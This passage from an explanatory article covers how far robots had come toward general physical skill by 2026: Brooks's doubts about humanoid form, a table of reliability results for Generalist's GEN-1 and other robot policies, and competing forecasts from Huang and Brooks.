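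The argument that robots should be human-like because our tools and rooms are built for people is about convenience, and rooms can change too. Brooks points out that most industrial robot hands are still two parallel fingers or a suction cup, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for factory work. Online shops have adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grip. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoid" robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in this.

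Legged robots can also fall and injure people, a danger that wheeled robots mostly avoid. According to Scientific American, Brooks therefore advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

A physical AGI would therefore need some way to move, grip and sense. Human-like hands make human data easier to use, but none of these studies found a skill that only a human-shaped robot could learn.

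### What robots could do reliably by late 2026

The most reliable robots in commercial use did narrow jobs. Goldberg's examples from 2025 were Waymo's driverless taxis, which called on remote human operators in unfamiliar situations, and Ambi's parcel sorters, which dropped packages a few times an hour. Both combined learning with classical engineering.

Policies that rely almost entirely on learning reached similar reliability on chosen tasks in 2026. In April, Generalist reported that its new model GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts, folded more than 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks, each in an unbroken run. Across the tasks Generalist used for comparison, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for a model without the large-scale training. Each task took only about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier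 systems took 34.

If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n, provided nobody picked the run from several attempts. That limit is one failure in 600 for the blocks, but for the T-shirts the rate could still be as high as one in 29. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success, and that some jobs would need more than that.

Reliability dropped quickly when the tasks became more varied or the surroundings less familiar.

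| Tested in 2026 | Preparation for the tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, selected tasks | About an hour of robot data each | 99% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, four difficult tasks | Under ten hours of data each, on average | 75% |
| *UniWAM*, four kinds of instruction | 200 demonstrations each | 67.5% |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, 100 tasks in new surroundings | None | 44% |
| Wu and colleagues, 100 tasks on four robots | 130 demonstrations each | 17% |

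The table can't be used to rank the policies, because the tasks and robots differ. The last two rows show that the first row alone would be a misleading summary of the field. A buyer could train a robot for one chosen job and expect good results, but nobody could yet buy a robot that would do whatever came up in a home.

Robots could do longer jobs, but less reliably. In UniWAM's test, a robot told only to tidy a desk completed five of the six steps on average, which included opening a drawer, putting an object inside and closing it. Xiaomi showed a robot packing a suitcase, which took more than ten minutes.

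In March 2025, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said the remaining gap was a few years from being closed. That September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The 2026 results support Huang's forecast for simple tasks at a fixed workplace, though the robots used were not walking humanoids. In October, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still treated the move from narrow automation to more general physical skill as a research problem.
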